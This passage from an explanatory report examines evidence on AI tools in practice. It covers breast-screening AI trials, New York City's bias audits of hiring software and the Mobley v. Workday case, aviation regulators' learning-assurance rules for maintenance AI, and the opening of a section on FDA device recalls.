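|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) |
| Call-backs, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Call-backs, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to 1.7) |

The weighting more than doubled the apparent gain in cancers found. It also turned a clearly higher call-back rate into a slightly lower one, probably because the radiologists who used the AI most also tended to call back more women. The corrections may well be right, since the researchers got similar answers with several other methods. But weighting can only correct for what the researchers recorded. If a radiologist glanced at the images and switched viewers because something looked odd, the weights would not account for it. Random assignment would have dealt with both the differences between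 radiologists and these unrecorded choices.

PRAIM also provides more direct evidence. When a radiologist was about to clear an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the software displayed a warning. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, and 204 of those women had cancer. The researchers count all 204 as cancers that screening would otherwise have missed, although the other radiologist reading the examination might have caught some of them.

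More than half of the weighted gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, an increase that could be due to chance. Because some ductal carcinoma in situ never becomes invasive, overdiagnosis is a bigger worry in PRAIM than in MASAI. Interval cancer rates would help show whether the extra detections are overdiagnosis, but PRAIM has not yet reported them.

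### Other trials and other cancers

Pooled results are more modest than MASAI's. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screens. Programmes with AI found 1.01 times as many cancers as standard double reading (95% interval 0.96 to 1.07) and called back 1.00 times as many women (0.88 to 1.15). These averages combine live studies with tests on archived screens, and AI used as an extra reader with AI used for triage. They are therefore a poor forecast for any single programme, but they are a reason not to expect every programme to match MASAI's 29% rise in cancers found.

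A second Swedish trial, ScreenTrustMRI, instead used AI to identify women at high risk after a normal mammogram, and compared those who got an MRI scan with those who did not. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports results for 1,315 women over 27 months. The main outcome was any one of an interval cancer, an invasive cancer over 15 mm, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. It occurred in 26.1 per 1,000 women without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. If the groups were about equal in size, that is roughly 17 women without MRI and 3 with it.

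This is good evidence that MRI helps the women whom this software selects. It is weaker evidence of how well the software selects them, because the software selected the women in both groups. The trial did not compare the software with another way of selecting women, such as by breast density, or count the cancers among women whom the software rated as low-risk.

There is less evidence on AI for other cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit for AI that flags findings in breast screening and colonoscopy, the two uses it identifies as backed by randomised trials. A hospital that buys AI for another cancer may have to rely on archive tests and reader experiments.

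### Why trials might be enough

Trials like MASAI support the best argument for relying on tests, which is that patients need a treatment to work, and a trial can show that it does even if nobody knows why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilizes mood. On this argument, hospitals should use an AI system that reads mammograms well in a trial, even if nobody can explain its scores.

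Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until trials proved them wrong. Researchers had plausible reasons to give beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but the people who took them were more likely to get lung cancer and more likely to die. Radiologists can't fully explain their own judgements either. A hospital that picked a less accurate system because it was easier to explain would miss cancers it could have found.

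In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge that such a choice is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that designers have to take this into account. They are partly right, since an accurate flag is useless if readers dismiss it, as British panels did with flags on 93 cancers. But a trial's results already reflect such dismissals. If the Swedish radiologists had ignored Transpara's correct marks, MASAI's results would have been worse. The objection is a good reason to test AI with the people who will use it, but it doesn't show that a trial is insufficient.

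### What changes after the trial

A more serious weakness of the comparison with drugs is that AI software keeps changing. A drug trial is informative about future patients partly because their tablets will contain the same molecule. MASAI, however, tested Transpara 1.7, and clinics could already use version 2.1 in December 2024, 13 months before the trial's final results appeared.

The newer version is probably better, but it would change how MASAI's triage works. Under the Swedish rules, a single radiologist would have read 95 of the 737 screen-detected cancers in Larsen and colleagues' Norwegian data with the old version, and 48 with the new one. However, 11 cancers that scored 10 with the old version scored lower with the new one and would have lost their second reader. Both radiologists had considered three of these at least moderately suspicious. The new version also gave the top score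 to 31% of the healthy women whom radiologists had called back by mistake, up from 25%, which could lead to more false alarms. No trial has measured the net effect of switching versions.

Researchers who run a live study have to decide what to do about such changes. GEMINI's team kept the X-ray machines unchanged, so its results come from stable conditions that no hospital can maintain for long. PRAIM's team allowed updates. The product had ten, with three changes to the underlying AI models, and the results are an average over all these versions. London's experience suggests that the thresholds would have needed attention even if the software had stayed the same, because the machines and the women being screened had changed.

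One defence of the drug comparison is that drugs change too. Patients in ordinary clinics are often older and sicker than those in trials, and a generic tablet comes from a different factory. But the maker of a generic doesn't usually have to repeat the original trials if it shows that its tablet delivers the same active ingredient to the blood at about the same rate and in the same amount. This is enough because pharmacologists know that the ingredient produces the effect, even when they don't know how.

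AI has no comparable shortcut. Two versions can have similar overall scores and still miss different cancers, and an X-ray upgrade that people can barely see can triple the number of flags. Not understanding a system does little harm while everything stays the same, but after a change nobody can say in advance whether it matters, so somebody has to test again. People who make the careful version of the drug argument accept this. They would limit each AI system to the tasks researchers have tested it on and require hospitals to check its accuracy again as conditions change.

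Hospitals can't check every software update by repeating the trial. MASAI took almost five years from enrolling the first woman to the final results, while the maker of PRAIM's software changed its models three times in 20 months. For most updates, a hospital will have to make do with a comparison on stored mammograms and a silent run on its own machines.

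## Published bias audits of hiring tools

Employers seldom publish tests of the software they use to screen applicants. Since July 2023, however, New York City's Local Law 144 has required some of them to publish bias audits showing how often a hiring tool selects people of each sex and race. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require such audits of commercial hiring software.

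### What Local Law 144 requires

*Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page from New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), lists the employer's duties. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish information about the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

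The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person's conclusion. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies.

The main number in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. This is exactly the threshold in the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines under which agencies would generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio is imprecise with so few applicants, and its 95% confidence interval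 runs from about 0.59 to 1.09.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The law also doesn't require auditors to test whether the tool picks good workers, which criterion validity studies measure. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows auditors to test more than it requires, but they rarely cover anything beyond sex and race, such as age or disability.

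Many tools produce a score instead of a decision. The auditor then reports the share of each group that scored above the median, even if the employer's real cut-off is much higher. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a normal distribution, and the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, about 540 men and 460 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5%, about 60 men and 40 women, the ratio drops to about two-thirds, but the published audit still shows 0.85.

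### What 116 audits reported

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organizations. The reports covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
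| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Sex or race unknown for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| No date for the tool's first use | 86% of audits |
| Test data instead of records of real use | 16% of reports |

All the ratios below 0.8 came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. In 41% of the sets of results with a ratio below 0.8, a non-white group's selection rate was less than four-fifths of the white applicants' rate. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

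Each audit contains many ratios, which makes the 53% figure less alarming. In the smaller collection that Wright and colleagues studied, 13 different reports contained 386 ratios, about 30 each, and only nine were below 0.8. If each ratio independently had the same chance of being low, about half of all reports would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios also come from very small groups, where a few decisions can change the result. A low ratio is a reason to look at the group's size and the employer's process before concluding that the tool is biased.

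A ratio above 1 should be impossible, since every group is supposed to be compared with the most selected one. Auditors had used other groups as the basis for comparison, partly because the city lets them leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. A ratio of 0.85 may therefore not mean the same thing in different audits.

The city allows test data when an employer has too few real records. In some audits, a random-number function in Python generated the applicants' scores. These scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 in a large sample whatever the tool does. Other test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

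Real records can mislead too, because auditors may pool data from several employers. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6. At a larger company, it selects 450 of 900 applicants of each sex. The pooled ratio is 0.96, and the first company can publish that figure. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. Audits of HireVue tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying results.

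Some companies made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, although the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said that tools had "passed" even when it did not know the sex or race of most of the applicants.

### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Applicants can decline to state their sex or race, and auditors leave those who do out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Let a be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, s the number of them selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all of the unknown applicants belong to this group, its true selection rate is lowest when the tool rejected all of them and highest when it selected all of them:

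s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The tool selected 40 of the 100 women. If there were another 50 applicants of unknown sex and all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 40/150 (27%) if the tool selected none of the 50, or as high as 90/150 (60%) if it selected them all. If the men's rate stays at 50%, the impact ratio is between 0.53 and 1.2, so the published 0.8 is weak evidence of whether the tool favours men or women.

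Using these bounds, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Under this assumption, 25 of the 50 unknown applicants in the example would be women, and the women's selection rate would be between 32% and 52%.

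Both percentages count a ratio as possibly low if it would be low in the worst case, in which the tool rejected every applicant of unknown sex or race assigned to the group. They are therefore not estimates of how many tools really fall below the mark. The 28% figure also depends on people of all groups being equally willing to state their sex and race, which Gerchick and colleagues consider unlikely.

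Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the number of unknown applicants, but not how many of them the tool selected. Employers could narrow the range at no cost by publishing that number too. If the tool selected 20 of the 50, the women's rate must be between 31% (40 of 130) and 50% (60 of 120).

### Missing audits and weak enforcement

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and also wrote to the employers. In all, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted a report.

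The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that is exempt, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

Employers also have a reason to hide bad results. A year of fines at the top rate for a single violation would cost $547,500, while a published low ratio could help applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case. Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, and auditors told them that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer removed a report with low ratios before the students began their search. The published ratios may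 therefore be better than those of hiring tools in general.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached DCWP. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving the quality and independence of the bias audits, the data and the public posting. All 32 companies had published an audit, so neither count includes employers that should have published one but did not.

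DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This isn't very reassuring from an agency that relied mainly on complaints and did not receive most of the test complaints. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the ones that the state auditors had identified. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.)

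Enforcement may become stricter. DCWP has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division for complex investigations, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm says algorithmic decisions are among the agency's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

### What *Mobley v. Workday* has brought to light

Lawsuits can force companies to disclose facts that no audit requires. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, job applicants accuse the software company Workday of discriminating by race, sex, age and disability. The court has not decided whether Workday's software is biased.

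The court's rulings so far concern who can sue and on what grounds. The plaintiffs argue that a vendor can be liable as an "agent" of the employers who use its software, and in July 2024 the court allowed their claims to proceed, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed most of the claims about unintended effects, as Dorrian reports in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants to join the age claim as a group. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the standard at this stage is low and courts examine the evidence more closely later. Claims under California law can also proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

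A court order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* describes a tool that compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low. In November 2026, Workday said in court filings that the plaintiffs were challenging three features, which two companies had built and trained on different data. It said each customer decides whether to switch the features on and how to configure them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes these filings, which contain Workday's arguments, not the court's findings.

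More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Workday says that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data Workday and others handed over does not include it. If so, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for age from that data. Local Law 144 would not have required one because it does not cover age.

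Workday also argues that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are harmless. Most applicants for most jobs get rejected, so applicants would report many such outcomes at both groups of employers even if the features were biased. A useful comparison would need rejection rates by age, with and without each feature. The judge will hear arguments on March 9, 2027, about whether the applicants can continue as a group.

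### Duties outside New York City

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, since they can't blame the software for a biased result. *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that California's regulators have also increased their scrutiny of hiring AI. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that included yearly impact assessments, but in 2025 legislators postponed its start.

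The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, requires much more than an impact ratio. It classifies software that filters job applications as high-risk, and makers of such software must examine their data for bias, document the software's accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Makers can generally assess their own compliance, whereas New York requires an independent auditor. The Act's requirements for high-risk software were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

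### Whether the audits are worth having

The best argument for bias audits is that they count many decisions together, so they can reveal the kind of bias that people followed in the University of Washington experiment. Publishing the audits may also change what employers do. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such hiring tools for jobs in New York City because of the law, though this doesn't show that applicants there were treated more fairly.

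The main argument against these audits is that an impact ratio can be wrong in both directions. Suppose a tool picks the best 50 of 100 men and a random 50 of 100 women. Its ratio is a perfect 1.0, but good female applicants have a much worse chance than good male ones. Conversely, if a job requires a licence that a larger share of the male applicants hold, a tool that correctly checks for it will have a ratio below 1. A name-swap experiment wouldn't detect the first problem if the tool ranks women at random whatever their names, and it wouldn't show that the licence explains the low ratio in the second case.

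Groves and colleagues conclude that the law has failed to create an effective auditing regime. Their interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and the audited company usually chooses and pays its own. Many of the failures have practical remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register, permanent copies of old audits, a version number for every tool, and results at the thresholds employers actually use. With those changes, audits could give adequate warning of unequal selection.

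### What an auditor would need to see

The auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. This is partly because Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, most of whom rent their software. These employers often can't see the training data or how the model works, so they can't pass that information on to an auditor.

The access an auditor needs depends on the question:

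| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Does this employer select groups at different rates? | Its own applicants' scores, outcomes and groups, and its threshold |
| Does the tool react to details that should not matter? | Permission to run altered applications through the version in use |
| Which part of the tool causes a difference? | Permission to run any test on the model or its parts |
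| Does the tool select good workers? | Later job performance, including for some people the tool rejected |

In *Workday Case Shows Auditing AI Hiring Tools Is Crucial* (2025), the consultancy Charles River Associates suggests "replay tests", in which the auditor takes old applications, changes the applicant's race, sex or age, and runs them through the model again. If the tool never reads the changed field but responds to clues elsewhere, such as a graduation year or a women's sports team, the auditor has to change those clues as well, without changing the applicant's qualifications.

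On the third question, Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test over a secure connection without seeing the model's internal numbers. This would protect trade secrets and let auditors examine the model much more closely than they can with a spreadsheet of past scores. The fourth question is harder, because employers have no performance records for the applicants they rejected.

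## Approval rules and service experience in aircraft maintenance

New York's audit law requires auditors to measure how often a finished hiring tool selects each group, but not to examine how the vendor built it. Aviation authorities ask how developers built a system because no feasible test of the finished product can show that it will fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. For conventional software, they rely on development assurance, in which engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and check every step.

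Requirements can't be traced to code in a machine-learning system, because no line of code corresponds to a requirement such as "find cracks longer than 2 mm". The FAA's *Technical Discipline*, a page about its work on machine learning, states that assuring the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". In a concept paper of March 2024 (Issue 02), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed a replacement called learning assurance. Under this approach, developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new cases. The paper is guidance, not law, but EASA can apply it to individual approval projects.

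### Learning assurance step by step

The developer first defines the conditions in which people may use the system. For software that reads borescope images, these might include the engine models, the types of damage, and acceptable ranges for brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The software should also detect images that fall outside these limits.

Next, the developer checks that the data cover those conditions. One method EASA suggests is to divide the conditions into cells and count the examples in each. With five parameters and ten ranges for each, there are 100,000 cells, more than the 58,269 frames in Tse's borescope experiment. Some conditions are also hard to list, such as all the backgrounds that could appear in a photograph. EASA therefore expects developers to use several methods, chosen case by case, and a lot of expert judgement.

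The developer then splits the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions of the model, and a test set. In safety-related systems, the test set must not share any data point with the other two. Read literally, this rule would still allow one photograph of a blade in the training set and another photograph of the same blade in the test set. If the model does badly on the test and the developer changes it in response, the test set may no longer be valid and the developer may need a new one, which is hard to assemble when cracked parts are scarce.

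During training, the developer has to record the model's design, settings and starting values, show that repeating the process gives a similar model, and analyse how much the result depends on random starting values or wrong labels. This addresses a problem found by D'Amour and colleagues, whose models had equal test scores but behaved differently on new kinds of cases. EASA does not yet accept systems that keep learning in use, which would probably exclude the self-adjusting network that Wang and colleagues built for blade inspection.

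The developer verifies the model by running it on the test set, adding noise to the inputs, and trying rare conditions and inputs designed to fool it. The developer repeats much of this testing after converting the model to run on the actual device, because the conversion can change its output.

EASA also wants a limit on how much worse the model could do in service than in development, known as a generalisation bound. Let n be the number of training images and δ the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Let d be the VC dimension, the largest number of images that models of this type could label in every possible way. One bound that EASA quotes limits the gap between the error rate in training and the error rate on new images to

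√{[d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n}

If d is 10,000, n is 100,000 and δ is 5%, the gap could be as large as 55 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 35 million training images. Most modern networks have a much larger d. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

The alternative is to calculate a bound from separate test data, which does not depend on the model's complexity. For m independent test images and confidence 1 − δ, a standard formula limits the true error rate to at most √[ln(1/δ)/(2m)] above the measured rate. With 600 images, that margin is 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. This part of learning assurance therefore relies on an ordinary test, and the test images must, as usual, resemble those in service.

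After approval, the system has to record data so that its maker can watch for changes in its inputs or performance and investigators can work out what it did before an accident.

Even if a developer follows these steps, EASA will initially not accept learned components at levels A and B, which engineers assign to components whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It says that there is little operating experience with the guidance, and that some methods for showing compliance at the highest levels do not exist yet. If a developer can't explain or verify a model well enough, EASA may also require a separate layer of protection around it.

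### Who decides and who signs

EASA classifies AI by how much authority it has:

| Level | What the software does | Example in maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supplies or analyses information | Predicts corrosion in each area of an aircraft |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Classifies damage in a heat image for an inspector |
| 2 | Chooses and carries out actions while a person oversees it and can override it | None in the concept paper |
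| 3 | Has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or not at all | Withdraws an aircraft from service when it finds a problem |

Under European rules, a person must sign for finished maintenance work and release the aircraft to service. Level 1 systems fit the current rules. EASA thinks Level 2 may also fit, though the need for a signature could limit what the software does. Level 3 would need major changes to the rules, because aircraft would stay in service until software flagged a problem, whereas now they return to service only when a person approves.

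The concept paper also describes a simpler route for inspection equipment. A maintenance company may replace the manufacturer's specified equipment if it shows the authority that the alternative detects damage equally well. For AI, EASA compares this to calibration. The user trains the model on samples defined by the aircraft manufacturer, then shows that it classifies all of them correctly. If the user trains and tests the model on the same samples, a perfect score may only mean that the model has memorized them. Even with 20 new samples, a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of 14%. This route is much closer to testing the finished product than the approach in the rest of the paper, but the test is weak unless the authority asks for more.

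In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) adds that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. The exemption therefore depends on what counts as independent. EASA itself warns that an inspector may look less carefully at an image after the software has marked it as clean. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, mammogram readers caught far fewer of the AI's misses when they read with it than when they read alone. If inspectors react similarly, a check that exempts the software from qualification may catch far fewer of its errors than the authority assumes.

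### The state of the rules in late 2026

None of this is yet binding European law. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on the trustworthiness of AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposed rules, which EASA calls "detailed specifications", are general standards for Level 1 and Level 2 systems. A second proposal, which would adapt them to individual fields such as maintenance, was due in 2026, according to *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025). Comments on the first proposal closed in March. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that in September EASA had yet to respond to them or publish the second proposal. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft of Issue 03 of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to Level 3.

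The US FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* requires AI to be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. But the FAA also says the industry lacks a method for assuring that safety, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA’s initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* says the FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting and may get worse. The FAA holds the designer and developer responsible in either case. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

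The missing method may come from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, which formed a joint committee on AI in 2019. Their standard for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning is late. In August 2025, their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft, with a target of December 31, 2026.

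Maintenance rules may take longer to agree on than design rules. According to EASA, only about a dozen countries certify the design of large aircraft, while more than a hundred register aircraft and oversee their maintenance.

### Three chances to find a crack

Airlines rely on repeated inspections to find cracks. Engineers estimate how fast a crack would grow and schedule the inspections so that missing it once need not cause an accident. Suppose a crack takes 6,000 flights to grow from a detectable length to a dangerous one. Inspections every 2,000 flights give three chances to find it. If each inspection misses it with probability 0.2 and the misses are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.2³, or 0.008. If the same cause makes all three miss it, the probability can be as high as 0.2.

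The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose a tenth of cracks are in places the camera can't see, and each inspection independently misses 11% of the others. A single inspection still misses 20% overall:

| Assumption | Chance that all three inspections miss the crack |
|---|---|
| All misses are independent | 0.8% |
| A tenth of cracks are out of the camera's view | 10.1% |
| The same, but one inspection uses ultrasound and independently misses 20% of all cracks | 2.2% |
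| The same cause defeats all three | 20% |

A fourth inspection with the same camera would barely lower the 10.1% figure, while replacing one camera inspection with ultrasound cuts it by more than three-quarters. Growth also makes visible cracks easier to find, but it doesn't expose hidden ones.

AI could make it more common for successive inspections to miss a crack for the same reason. Different people usually carry out these inspections, whereas an airline may use one version of the software for all of them. If that software always misses the same 10% of cracks, three inspections will still miss 10%. Three human inspectors who each miss 20% independently would together miss only 0.8%. Human misses are not fully independent either, but software that does better than a person on a single inspection could still miss more cracks over repeated inspections.

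Cracks can escape repeated inspection even when no AI is involved. In April 2018, a fan blade on a Southwest Airlines Boeing 737 broke because of a fatigue crack, and a passenger died. More inspections of the kind the blade had already received would have added little. US investigators concluded that neither the dye inspection at its last overhaul nor the later visual checks were likely to have revealed the crack.

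Defect reports provide another safeguard. When they show a dangerous pattern, the authority can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or replace a part. Three days after the Southwest accident, the FAA ordered ultrasonic inspections of the most heavily used engines of that type within 20 days. But this safeguard can be slow. Another Southwest engine of the same type had lost a blade in 2016, and the FAA had proposed ultrasonic inspections in 2017 but had not required them before the accident.

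Defect reports will be much more useful for assessing AI inspection software if maintenance companies keep the images it analysed. When an inspector finds a long crack, engineers can check whether it was visible in the previous images and whether the software flagged it. Without those images, they can't tell whether the software missed the crack or whether the crack was hidden or had not yet formed. EASA expects that authorities may need new guidance on analysing reported failures to find faults in the design of AI components.

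### Drones that take the pictures

The clearest approvals so far are for drones that photograph the outside of aircraft. Aviation Week's *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution* describes two routes. An airline can add the drone to its own maintenance manual and prove to its aviation authority that the method is equivalent to a traditional inspection. That approval can cover many aircraft types but applies only to that airline. Alternatively, the aircraft manufacturer can list the drone in its manual for a particular task and aircraft type, which lets any operator of that type use it for that task.

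Delta took the airline route and won FAA acceptance of drone inspections for its Airbus and Boeing aircraft in early 2024. It compared drone and traditional inspections across different shifts, technicians and aircraft types while FAA staff observed. The FAA has also authorized United to use drones for conditional inspections. In Switzerland, Jet Aviation is allowed to use them for general visual inspections and to look for lightning damage, and Singapore has authorized ST Engineering to use them. Airbus has approved drones made by Mainblades and Donecle, and Boeing has included them in its 737 manual.

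These approvals do not show that AI can find damage. Delta's maintenance team reviews every photograph, and the head of Mainblades says current approvals still require human review. Singapore's regulator had received no request to use AI in drone inspections, but would want the AI's results to be similar to or better than an aircraft engineer's.

The makers hope that AI will speed up the review. Aviation Week reports that users of Mainblades' software take 20 to 30 seconds per photograph, and the company wants to cut this to under 10. For 800 photographs, the review would then take little more than two hours instead of about five and a half. Donecle wants its AI to eventually remove the easy images, perhaps 500 out of 1,000, so that technicians never see them. Under EASA's approach, the software would then need qualification, because nobody would independently verify its decisions on those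 images. Donecle does not expect fully qualified AI to complete inspection tasks until around 2028.

Donecle's chief executive says the company sees AI outperforming people on small cracks and lightning strikes. The article gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate to support this, and no results from Delta's comparison. An airline with only such a claim can't work out how many damaged areas would appear in the 500 images nobody checks, or whether it needs to inspect more often to make up for the missed damage.

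### Predictive maintenance and its missing failures

The harm from an error in predictive maintenance depends on how the airline uses the predictions. If warnings only add removals and inspections to the normal schedule, a missed failure leaves the aircraft about as safe as before. If the airline also postpones inspections when the software predicts no problem, a wrong prediction removes a safeguard. In the crack example, losing one of three independent inspections raises the chance of missing the crack from 0.8% to 4%. EASA's corrosion example includes both uses: heavily exposed areas are inspected earlier and areas with little exposure later. EASA expects this to improve safety and cut costs, but the savings from later inspections depend on the predictions being right.

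To judge such a system, an airline needs to know how many warnings were false, how many removed parts had no fault, and how many parts failed without a warning. Suppose an airline has 2,000 pumps, of which 20 would fail within a year. The software flags 50 pumps, including 15 of those 20. If the airline removes all 50, it removes 35 sound pumps, and five pumps still in service fail without a warning. The software catches 75% of the failures, but only 30% of its warnings are correct.

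The airline's records may not match the real number of faults. Mechanics call a removal "no fault found" when the part passes its tests in the workshop. The warning may have been false, or the fault may appear only when the part is cold or vibrating in flight. If the workshop can reproduce only ten of the 15 real faults, the airline will record 40 removals as "no fault found", and the software will appear to be right only 20% of the time. Worse, the other five faulty pumps may go back into service. A workshop may also make the opposite mistake and count ordinary wear as proof that a pump was about to fail.

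The maintenance company FL Technics uses AI in predictive maintenance, but its chief executive, Žilvinas Lapinskas, said in March 2026 that there was not yet enough evidence that AI tools meet all of the company's requirements for efficiency, safety and speed. The company's account does not give the number of false warnings, missed failures or removed parts that had no fault. The Aerospace Technology Institute also describes AI in aerospace as "yet to be proven in full-scale implementation".

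An airline can collect better evidence by running the software silently on parts that have a backup and whose failure would not endanger the aircraft, and counting how many of the flagged parts fail. It can't safely do this with parts such as turbine disks, so it has to examine each one it removes and investigate every failure that came without a warning. Those failures are rare in any one fleet, so airlines would probably have to pool their records to estimate how many the software misses.

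## Device recalls and monitoring of medical AI in use

Medical AI has a public record of products that went wrong, which predictive maintenance lacks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists of authorized AI devices, device recalls and reported incidents. A device recall is the correction or withdrawal of a medical product already on the market. Researchers have used the FDA's lists to find out how often products fail after passing review.

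### What clearance requires

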